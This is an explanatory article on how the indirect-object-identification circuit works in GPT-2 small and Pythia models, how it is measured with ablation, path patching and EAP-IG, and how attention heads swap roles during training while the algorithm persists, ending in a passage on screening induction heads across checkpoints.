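# How a circuit's algorithm can persist while its attention heads change during training

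## Circuits, attention heads and the name-completion task

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out one task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers look for circuits in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. Most published circuits come from studies of a single, fully trained model. A smaller number of studies examine the same model at many points in its training, and they have found that a model can keep solving a task by the same sequence of steps while different parts come to perform them.

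### What the parts of a language model do

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, but circuit researchers often use the logits directly and subtract a wrong answer's logit from the right answer's. This logit difference is positive when the model scores the right answer higher, and a larger difference means the model favors that answer more strongly.

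Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update for layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

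where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. No layer overwrites the stream. Its final state is therefore a sum, the original encoding plus everything the layers have written, and (leaving aside some rescaling) one can ask how much of the sum came from any one part.

The attention term is a sum over several attention heads, which move information between positions. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, while the values determine what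 information it moves. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word a large share of the weight.

The other term, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately and cannot move information between positions. Barez and colleagues associate MLP layers mainly with transforming features and retrieving facts.

A component is one head, one MLP layer or one neuron, identified by its position in the network. For example, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. A component's role is what it does in a task, and a head's role can change during training while its position stays the same.

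Training adjusts the weights in all these components a little at a time, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment. Most developers publish only the last checkpoint. The standard exception is the *Pythia* suite (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each model. One checkpoint is from before training, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 are from every thousandth step. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart and a full run covers about 300 billion. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on deduplicated text, and all models of a version train on the same data in the same order.

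Pythia differs from the equations above only in that a layer's heads and MLP both read the stream as the previous layer left it, so a head's output cannot reach the MLP in the same layer. Pythia models have also been trained nine more times with different random seeds, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) recommends using these runs to check whether a result holds beyond a single run. The 160-million-parameter model has 12 layers of 12 heads, the same layout as GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model in which researchers worked out the best-known circuit.

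### Indirect object identification

That circuit completes prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary". John is the subject of the sentence and Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose it in *Interpretability in the Wild* partly because a simple algorithm can solve it. The algorithm finds the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the name that remains. Here, "algorithm" means the sequence of steps and the information that passes between them.

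The prompts were generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation backward from the output, but it is easier to follow in the order the model runs it.

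The circuit detects the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads there attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads produce the same result indirectly, using the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At "and", the word after the first "John", the previous-token head writes that the preceding token was "John". The induction head at the second "John" attends to "and" because that position carries this information. In ordinary text, induction heads continue repeated patterns: if A was followed by B earlier, they raise the logit of B when A appears again. In the IOI circuit, their output instead indicates that "John" is a repeat and acts as a pointer to its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues did not establish how induction heads come to produce this kind of pointer.

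All of this information is at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at the final "to". S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move the information between the two positions. They put an average of 0.51 of their attention from "to" on the second "John", and their output at "to" changes the queries of heads in later layers. This output contains a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which gives the location of its first occurrence. Both signals make later heads attend less to "John".

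Name-mover heads perform the last step. They also act at "to", where they attend to earlier names and copy whichever name they attend to into the prediction. With "John" inhibited, most of their attention to names goes to "Mary"; attention to the indirect object averaged 0.59. Wang and colleagues tested the copying by computing what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

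The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Each head acts only at particular token positions, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Two classes not yet described are negative name movers, which attend to the correct name and lower its logit, and backup name movers, which mostly matter once an experimenter has removed the main name movers. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows these roles through Pythia's training and treats negative name movers as cases of a more general role, copy suppression. It also tracks successor heads, which belong to a different task, completing year ranges such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17".

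| Role | What a head in this role does | Heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attends to the token just before and carries information about it forward | 2 |
| Duplicate-token | Attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token | 3 |
| Induction | Attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | 4 |
| S-inhibition | Turns name movers' attention away from the repeated name | 4 |
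| Name-mover | Attends to a name and raises its logit | 3 |
| Copy-suppression (negative name-mover) | Attends to an earlier word that the model already favors as its prediction and lowers that word's logit | 2 |
| Backup name-mover | Takes up the copying after the removal of the name movers | 8 |
| Successor | Attends to an item in a series, such as "Thursday", and raises the next, "Friday" | 0 |

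The counts for duplicate-token and induction heads include three heads with blurrier attention patterns, which Wang and colleagues labeled "fuzzy".

### Testing which heads matter

The claims above rest on interventions, in which researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect on the output. Attention patterns alone are only suggestive, because a head can attend to "Mary" without affecting the answer.

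A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is usually defined as a small subgraph that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task.

**Ablation** replaces a component's output with something uninformative. The crudest version sets the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output being there. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This preserves the information that the head is passing on some name but removes which name it is. Ablating components one at a time can miss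 their combined importance. In one side experiment, knocking out any single MLP layer after the first left GPT-2 small good at the task, but knocking out all of them together left it unable to do the task at all.

**Activation patching** replaces an output with the output that the same component produces on a different prompt. Because the substitute carries specific information, patching can show what a component transmits as well as whether it matters. Wang and colleagues took the four S-inhibition heads and patched in their outputs from sentences in which the two people had exchanged roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so that the model now preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". They then reversed the two signals separately. With only the token signal reversed the logit difference was 1.77, and with only the position signal reversed it was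 −0.99. The whole set of patching results fits a simple sum,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

in which each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is random. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. GPT-2 small evidently relies more on where the repeated name stood than on which name it was.

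**Path patching** narrows the intervention to one route. An S-inhibition head could affect the answer through the name movers or in some other way, and ordinary patching measures these effects together. To isolate the route through the name movers' queries, Wang and colleagues first ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with three random names, and recorded every head's output. They then reran the original prompt with all heads frozen at their original outputs, except for the S-inhibition heads, which received their outputs from the altered version. This run gave the queries that the name movers would compute from the altered S-inhibition outputs. In a last run on the original prompt, they replaced only those queries and let everything downstream recompute. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Patching any one of the four S-inhibition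 heads along the same route lowered the logit difference. The method excludes every path that passes through another head between sender and receiver, but it includes paths through the MLP layers between them, because those layers also recompute.

**Faithfulness** measures how well the subgraph performs the task by itself. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all heads outside their circuit and compared the remaining logit difference with the full model's. It was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance. That figure covers only attention heads, because the MLP layers stayed in place.

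Later work usually tests edges instead, and fills everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted twin of the prompt. For IOI, Tigges and colleagues use a twin in which Mary does the giving, so that "John" becomes the right answer. Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $m$ is the circuit's score, $b$ the full model's score on the normal prompts and $b'$ its score on the corrupted ones. Suppose the full model scores 3.5 on the normal prompts and −3.5 on the twins. A circuit that scores 2.1 then has a faithfulness of 5.6/7, or 0.8.

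A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who found only one would still measure perfect faithfulness. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that performance falls equally in both. Removing random heads or whole classes of heads revealed little difference, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So GPT-2 small has ways of doing IOI that the 26 heads do not capture.

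Work from 2026 supports the list of heads but also shows gaps in it. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked components using gradients from paraphrased prompts, without corrupted counterparts, and the heads in its top-ten selections for GPT-2 small all belonged to the known IOI circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined prompts that the model gets wrong and found that inputs missing from the circuit, including information about the object being given, change what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Patching this altered signal into the name movers' queries was enough to select the wrong name on 120 of 137 error prompts. The three-step account therefore describes well how the model usually succeeds, but it leaves out some of what influences the result.

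### Finding and comparing circuits at many checkpoints

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand. That is hardly practical for 154 checkpoints, and patching every edge in turn is slow as well, since each edge needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it takes the difference between $u$'s outputs on the corrupted and normal prompts and multiplies it by the gradient at $v$'s input, meaning the rate at which the model's loss on the task changes with that input. A single gradient can mislead, because the loss may happen to be flat at the normal prompt even though a larger change would matter a great deal. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, five in their experiments, a technique known as integrated gradients:

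$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the normal and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the encodings of those prompts, and $m$ is now the number of blends. The method, EAP-IG, is still in use, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, includes it among its stable algorithms. Tigges and colleagues ran it at each Pythia checkpoint and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. EAP-IG is an approximation, and IOI is one of the tasks where it works less well. When Hanna and colleagues used the logit difference to score edges in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8.

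Once each checkpoint has a circuit, we can measure how much any two circuits share. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Small differences between circuits lower it quickly. If two circuits have ten heads each and share eight, they have twelve distinct heads between them, so their overlap is 8/12, or about 0.67.

A moderate overlap is also hard to interpret. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming the country of a capital city with its circuit for naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems). The node overlap was 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. This asymmetry, which a single overlap figure cannot show, is probably because the category circuit is much larger. Hanna and colleagues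 recommend measuring faithfulness separately.

Comparing checkpoints of one model raises the harder question of whether a circuit remains the same when another head takes over one of its roles. For example, one head might copy "Mary" to the output early in training, and fifty billion tokens later a head in another layer might do so instead, still guided by S-inhibition heads that rely on detecting the repeated name. The Jaccard overlap between the two circuits would be lower, but a path-patching test of whether S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, whichever heads those are, could give the same result at both checkpoints.

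## How heads exchanged roles in Pythia while the algorithm held

The evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads performing it comes first from Tigges and colleagues, who searched for circuits throughout the training of five Pythia models. They wanted to know whether circuits last because developers often keep training a model after pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. If circuits lasted only a few billion tokens of training, a description of one would soon be out of date.

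### Four tasks and five models

The study uses four tasks that small models can learn and that earlier researchers had already analyzed in other models.

| Task | Example prompt | Corrupted twin | Score | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary does the giving | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 70 |
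| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "Mary" replaces "Paul" | Logit of "he" minus logit of "she" | 70 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | The first year ends in "01" | Probability of valid years minus probability of invalid ones | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability of verbs that agree minus probability of verbs that do not | 200 |

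The logit difference suits a task with one right answer and one wrong one. Greater-Than has many of each, since a war that began in 1732 could end in any later year of the century, so its score adds up probabilities:

$$\sum_{y=33}^{99} p(y) \;-\; \sum_{y=00}^{32} p(y).$$

The pronoun and agreement tasks depend mainly on MLP layers and involve little attention-head activity, so the study's findings about heads and their roles concern IOI and Greater-Than.

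Tigges and colleagues ran EAP-IG, the gradient-based method for scoring edges, on models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They ranked edges by absolute score, then used a binary search over circuit sizes from one edge to 5% of all edges to find the smallest circuit that kept 80% of the model's performance. They measured only performance for the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, because finding circuits in them would have taken too much computation. They warn that circuits from the earliest checkpoints mean little, since the model cannot yet do the task.

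All but the smallest model ended at about the same level on each task. Once a model had started to learn a task, its score seldom fell by much. The clearest decline was in the 70-million-parameter model, which got worse at subject-verb agreement late in training. Larger models learned faster only up to a point. On IOI, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the learning curves of the two largest models were more like that of Pythia-160M. Performance was mostly steady after the initial learning, so any explanation of later changes in the heads has to account for that stability.

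### How to score a role

Claiming that a head has gained or lost a role requires measuring that role at each checkpoint. For this, Tigges and colleagues used scores from earlier work on each type of head.

The **copy score**, used to test name movers, is the share of cases in which a name would be among the five highest logits if the head attended only to that name. Wang and colleagues used the same test in GPT-2 small. The score assumes perfect attention, so it doesn't measure where the head actually attends.

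Similarly, the **succession score** is the share of numbers, days of the week and months for which the head would raise the next item in the sequence more than any other item in the test set. For "Tuesday", the next item is "Wednesday".

The scores for heads that detect repetition depend only on attention. Suppose a sequence of 50 tokens appears twice in a row. A duplicate-token head attends from a token in the second copy to the same token 50 places back, while an induction head attends 49 places back, to the token that came next in the first copy. Each score is the average attention weight at the relevant distance, which is one for the previous-token score.

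Copy suppression needs a longer procedure, called copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), which removes everything a head does except copy suppression. Of the head's contributions from earlier tokens, the procedure keeps only those from the 5% that the model is already most inclined to predict at the current position. From these, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of the token itself. Averages replace the rest. For example, in "All's fair in love and war", the model at "and" is already inclined to predict "love", so the ablation preserves whatever the head does there to lower "love". The score is

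$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}},$$

where $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ is how far this ablation shifts the model's output probabilities and $D_{\text{MA}}$ is how far they shift when an average replaces the head's whole output. Both are averages over ordinary web text, and the distance is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If the selective ablation shifts the output a quarter as far as the full one, the score is 0.75, and copy suppression accounts for about three quarters of the head's effect.

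These scores describe a head's general behavior, some on artificial sequences and some on web text. They don't measure the head's effect on IOI, so a separate intervention is needed to establish whether the behavior matters for the task.

Tigges and colleagues added up each score over all the heads in a circuit and tracked the totals through training. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and Greater-Than performance rose immediately afterward. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period but at varying speeds. The timing was similar across model sizes, perhaps because all the models were trained on the same data and therefore on the same number of examples of each pattern. Some totals fell later in training. The total for successor behavior declined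 while Greater-Than performance held up, which could happen if fewer heads contributed and each had a larger effect.

### The heads that changed in Pythia-160M

To explain such declines, Tigges and colleagues tracked individual heads in the 160-million-parameter model, plotting up to five of the highest-scoring heads for each role. Head 4.6 began to score as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its successor behavior toward the end of training, just as head 11.0 took on more of it. Earlier studies, in which heads seemed to keep their roles once they had formed, covered at most 50 million tokens of training, while Pythia's training run is 6,000 times as long.

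Head 4.6 lost the name-mover role but remained useful. An earlier workshop paper by Tigges and colleagues lists it as an induction head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit at the end of training. The right-hand column below comes from a later study, discussed after the table.

| Role at the end of training | Heads | Of these, harmful to IOI at 4.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.6 | |
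| Induction | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 | 4.6, 4.11 |
| S-inhibition | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 | 6.6 |
| Name-mover | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 | 8.2, 10.7 |
| Copy-suppression, lowering the wrong name | 8.9 | |
| Negative name-mover | 9.1 | |
| Copy-suppression, lowering the right name | 9.5 | |

In Pythia, copy suppression helps performance because head 8.9 lowers the logit of the repeated name, whereas in GPT-2 small it lowers the logit of the correct name and so hurts performance. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names are already likely predictions by the time head 8.9 acts, and that the head responds most strongly to the one that occurs more often.

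Head 4.6 could not have received a signal from the final circuit's three S-inhibition heads, because they are in layers 6 and 7 and a head in layer 4 can read only what earlier layers have written. Either the model once had other S-inhibition heads in layers 0 to 3, or 4.6 copied names without an S-inhibition signal and was never a name mover in the full sense. We can't tell which from a copy score, because it is calculated as if the head attended perfectly.

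Evidence in *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) favors the second explanation, at least for the time when 4.6 first scored as a name mover. Dahiya and Blondin studied the same released model on the same task and found that it goes through a period of preferring the wrong name. At step 2000, after about 4.2 billion tokens, the model scored the correct name above the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts. They then ranked heads by how strongly each one's direct contribution favored the repeated name, and the top five were 5.9, 10.7, 5.5, 4.6 and 9.7. So 4.6 was pushing the model toward "John" at about the time it began to score as a name mover.

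They also screened all 144 heads at that checkpoint and found 21 whose removal improved the model's answer. On new prompts, they replaced the outputs of all 21 with averages from sentences that had no repeated name, which raised the logit difference by 0.80. To test whether these heads copy names, they left the prompt unchanged and replaced only the value vectors that the 21 heads read at the first "John" with those of another name. The logit of the repeated name fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26, so the heads were copying whichever name they read there.

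Later in training, the combined effect of the same 21 heads changed from harming the answer to helping it. Five of them belong to the final circuit that Tigges and colleagues describe, including two of its four name movers. A head that copies whatever name it attends to harms the answer when it attends to "John" and helps when it attends to "Mary", and its copy score can be the same in both cases. Some of the change in a head's contribution to IOI may therefore come from changes in the heads that steer its attention. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a role that belongs to Greater-Than, and was also among the heads that wrote the wrong name in IOI. Because one head can have different roles in different tasks, a list of heads by role depends on the task.

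Some roles were more stable. Dahiya and Blondin found that ablating head 8.9 weakened the finished model's correct answer more than ablating any other head. Tigges and colleagues had labeled this head as helpful copy suppression. At step 2000, less than 1% of its attention from the final "to" went to the second "John". This rose to 85% by step 3000 and 93% by the end of training. Replacing the head's output with an average lowered the finished model's logit difference of 3.79 by 2.66. So a head that was active by about 6 billion tokens accounts for a large part of the finished model's preference for the correct answer, and turnover among name movers does not affect that part.

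### Overlap and size of the circuits

The role scores cover a few heads at a time. Tigges and colleagues measured change in whole circuits by computing the Jaccard overlap between the nodes of each checkpoint's circuit and those of earlier checkpoints. They smoothed the curve with an exponentially weighted average that gives equal weight to the current value and the past. This makes long trends easier to see but softens sudden changes. If the overlap dropped from a steady 0.8 to 0.4 at one checkpoint, the smoothed value there would be 0.6.

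Larger models had higher overlap on average and fewer abrupt swings. Overlap fluctuated most in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models. The pronoun circuit could still change considerably late in training, even though the models had learned that task long before.

A second set of curves, without smoothing, compares the circuit at each checkpoint with the final one. These curves fluctuate more, and nodes enter and leave the circuit at every checkpoint. But the curves generally rise, so the circuits gradually come to resemble the final one. When the comparison uses edges weighted by importance, the curve is smoother, rises slowly and stays high. Much of the change in membership between checkpoints therefore seems to involve parts of the circuit that matter little, and some of it could be noise from the discovery method.

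Circuit size also varied, with the number of nodes staying level for some combinations of model and task and rising and falling a great deal for others. Tigges and colleagues found no pattern in which combinations fluctuated. On average, larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and average node count was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and agreement, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. Each correlation is based on only five models, so it has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the Greater-Than result does. Tigges and colleagues suggest that in larger models more heads share the same role, rather than each head becoming more specialized.

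The greater stability of large models may also partly reflect the size of their circuits, because replacing one node lowers the overlap less in a larger circuit. If one node out of ten is replaced, the old and new circuits share nine of eleven distinct nodes, an overlap of 0.82. If one out of fifty is replaced, the overlap is 49/51, or 0.96. Larger models also have more components that could take over a role, which would tend to lower the overlap, and the published curves do not separate these effects.

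### Three ratios for testing the algorithm

A low overlap shows that the membership of a circuit has changed, but the new members might be doing the same work. To test this, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the IOI algorithm in the finished model. It has the same three stages as in GPT-2 small, which detects the repeated name, turns attention away from it and writes the answer, except that in Pythia helpful copy suppression joins in the last stage. They then devised a ratio for each stage and computed it at many checkpoints. In every case the question was how much of the influence on that stage comes from heads whose role is known:

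$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{known roles}} |e_h|}{\sum_{h \in \text{all heads}} |e_h|}.$$

Here $e_h$ is the effect of head $h$ along one route, measured by path patching. The calculation starts at the output and works backward.

To measure which heads write the answer, the researchers path-patch every head's direct route to the logits and record the change in logit difference. A head counts as a name mover, helpful or negative, if its copy score is above 10%, and as a copy-suppression head if its CSPA score is above 10%. The output ratio is the absolute effects of these heads divided by those of all heads.

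S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. To find them, path patching measures how much each earlier head affects the answer through the name movers identified in the previous step. A head counts as an S-inhibition head if ablating the positional information it sends lowers the logit difference through the name movers, reduces their attention to the indirect object and increases their attention to the subject. The S-inhibition ratio is the share of the total absolute effect that comes from these heads. The measurement excludes paths through copy-suppression heads because, in Pythia, those heads do not use the S-inhibition signal.

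**Detecting the repetition.** Finally, the S-inhibition heads become the receivers. A head that affects them counts as known if its induction or duplicate-token score is above the model's average. The researchers also inspected attention patterns by hand. They used these checks to calculate the repetition ratio.

An invented example shows how the output ratio can stay level while heads change. Suppose that at an early checkpoint two name movers, h1 and h2, have effects of 3.0 and 1.0 on the logit difference. Copy suppression contributes 0.5, and heads without a known role contribute 0.9. The known heads account for 4.5 of the total 5.4, so the output ratio is 83%. At a later checkpoint h1 has no effect, h2 has an effect of 1.2, and a third head, h3, has an effect of 2.8.

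| Effect on the logit difference | Early | Later, h3 is a name mover | Later, h3 has no known role | Later, h3 copies the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| h3 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| Copy suppression | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other heads without a known role | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output ratio | 83% | 83% | 31% | 83% |
| Sum with signs | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | −0.2 |

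If h3 is a name mover, the ratio is again 4.5/5.4, or 83%. Yet the set of name movers has gone from h1 and h2 to h2 and h3, and the Jaccard overlap between those sets is only 1/3. If h3 raises the correct name in some way that fits no known role, its 2.8 moves to the unclassified share. The known heads then account for 1.7 out of 5.4, and the ratio falls to 31%. So the test can fail, and it would fail if an unfamiliar mechanism took over a stage. (The last column matters for an objection discussed below.)

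Tigges and colleagues began measuring once all the relevant kinds of head had appeared in the circuit. From then on, they tested every checkpoint of Pythia-160M and about a third of the checkpoints of the 410-million, 1.4-billion and 2.8-billion models. They left out the 70-million model, which never learned IOI, and the two largest, which again required too much compute. Most ratios were above 50%, and the output ratio was above 70%. The ratios did not shift dramatically in any model, even while individual heads were changing roles.

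All the models had name movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads. They differed mainly at the repetition stage, where Pythia-160M relied on induction heads and had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models used both.

### Weaknesses of the test

Unlike the overlap curves, the ratios come from path patching, which intervenes on the model directly, so they avoid the errors of EAP-IG's gradient approximation. The thresholds are also the same at every checkpoint, so looser criteria at later checkpoints cannot explain a level ratio. Still, for several reasons, level ratios are weaker evidence of an unchanged algorithm than they first appear.

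One limitation is that the ratios hardly cover the role changes that motivated them. In the workshop paper by Tigges and colleagues, the plotted ratios begin only at around 30 billion tokens, when head 4.6 stopped scoring as a name mover, so they give little information about the model before that loss. The exchange between heads 5.9 and 11.0 falls within the measured period, but it involves successor heads, which belong to the Greater-Than task, and no one computed ratios for that task. The ratios do cover the later stretch of training, about 270 billion tokens, during which role scores and circuit membership continued to change.

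The result also depends on how easily a head qualifies for a role, because Tigges and colleagues reclassify heads at each checkpoint, which is necessary if new heads are to count at all. The 10% threshold for copy score is low. In GPT-2 small, name movers scored above 95% and an average head scored somewhere under 20%, so an unremarkable head might well have passed. The threshold for the repetition stage is even looser. If most heads in a model show almost no induction behavior, the average is close to zero and a faint tendency is enough to exceed it. Checking attention patterns by hand helps, but the paper gives no rule for that check. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but reply that using them consistently still allows a fair comparison between checkpoints. That is reasonable for detecting change, but it gives less assurance that the heads counted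 as name movers at 50 billion tokens and at 250 billion are doing the same thing.

The scale of the copy suppression scores is particularly unclear. The workshop paper plots CSPA scores for individual heads of Pythia-160M on an axis that runs only to about 0.006, and it doesn't explain how these scores relate to a 10% cutoff, which is far higher.

Using absolute values creates a separate problem. In the last column of the table, h3 copies the wrong name with an effect of −2.8, and the output ratio is still 83% even though the heads' combined effect has dropped from 5.4 to −0.2. This is plausible because Pythia-160M's final circuit includes two heads that lower the correct name, and Dahiya and Blondin found copying heads whose effect changed sign during training. Steady performance on IOI rules out a reversal as large as the one in the table, but a smaller shift in the balance between helpful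 and harmful heads could go unnoticed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether harmful heads count. In the main text, a head counts only if ablating it lowered the logit difference, which would exclude harmful heads, but the appendix includes negative name movers in the numerator.

Even if every head were classified correctly, a steady ratio would not show that the heads were passing on the same information. S-inhibition heads signal both the position and the identity of the repeated name, and a model could come to depend more on identity and less on position while the same heads supplied the same share of the total effect. Because the classification requires a positional signal, a complete switch to identity would lower the S-inhibition ratio, but a gradual shift might not. The ratios, as the appendix defines them, also compare attention heads only with other attention heads, so they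 leave out any work that moves into MLP layers. None of them tests the link from the previous-token head to the induction heads.

An experiment by Dahiya and Blondin gives some direct evidence on what passes between components at different times. They inserted the final weights of head 8.9 into the same head at step 2000, leaving the rest of the early model unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In the 410-million and 1-billion models, the same operation on the corresponding heads closed 68% and 41% of the gap. Evidently, the early model was already writing some of the information that copy suppression needs into the residual stream, in a form the late weights could use, before the head had learned to read it. Since the gap closed only partly, other components may also have changed after step 2000. The experiment does not test whether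 one name mover can replace another, because the head it studied kept its position in the network.

Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm only on IOI, because its circuit was the best understood of the four. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would behave differently. They also think no existing method can definitively show that a circuit is complete, so a circuit that keeps 80% of performance may still omit relevant parts. They do not settle why performance stays steady when heads change, but suggest self-repair as a plausible contributor. All their models come from one family and share an architecture and training data, which could partly explain the similarity between sizes.

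The evidence from outside Pythia is thinner and compares separate training runs. Dahiya and Blondin examined two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had trained independently. Early in training, information about the repeated name was harmful in both models, and the head that would later suppress that name had almost no effect. By the end, the information had become useful and the suppressing head mattered, but it was a different head in each model. Nobody has computed the three ratios for either model.

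## Induction heads: which ones leave, and what they do next

Heads also change roles in larger models and outside the Pythia family. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads through the training of three models, each with about a billion active parameters. Xu also removed heads after they had lost their induction pattern, to test whether the task still depended on them.

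### The standard two-head account

The previous-token and induction heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit work as a pair. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pairing in small models that have attention heads but no MLP layers. In a sequence A B … A, the previous-token head records at B that A came just before it. The induction head at the second A uses that record to attend to B, without having to attend to the first A, and raises B's logit.

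Previous-token heads and induction heads tend to appear together. In the small models of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), no head had either pattern at step 120. By step 200, as the loss dropped, the first layer had previous-token heads and the second had induction heads. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, as Barez and colleagues note, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads there by their behavior on repeated random tokens. They also found that models become much better at using earlier text in a narrow period, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and that this ability then stays level. A level ability doesn't show that the heads stay the same.

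### Screening every head at every checkpoint

Xu studies Pythia 1B, with 128 heads and 300 billion tokens of training; OLMo 1B, with 256 heads and about 3 trillion tokens; and OLMoE 1B-7B, with 256 heads and about 5 trillion tokens. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers has 64 alternative blocks, and each token passes through eight of them.

At eight to ten checkpoints per model, Xu ran 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each one contains a random token A followed by a random token B, then filler, then A again at the end, so B is the right continuation. For every head, Xu compared the attention from the final A to B with the attention that B would receive if the head spread its attention evenly:

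$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to B}}{1/(T-k)},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions, here one. The denominator is 1/255. A head passes the screen at a selectivity of 50, which means giving B about a fifth of its attention. Some scores in the study are above 255, the most this formula allows, so the actual baseline may have been the head's average attention to the other tokens. In that case the threshold is closer to a sixth.

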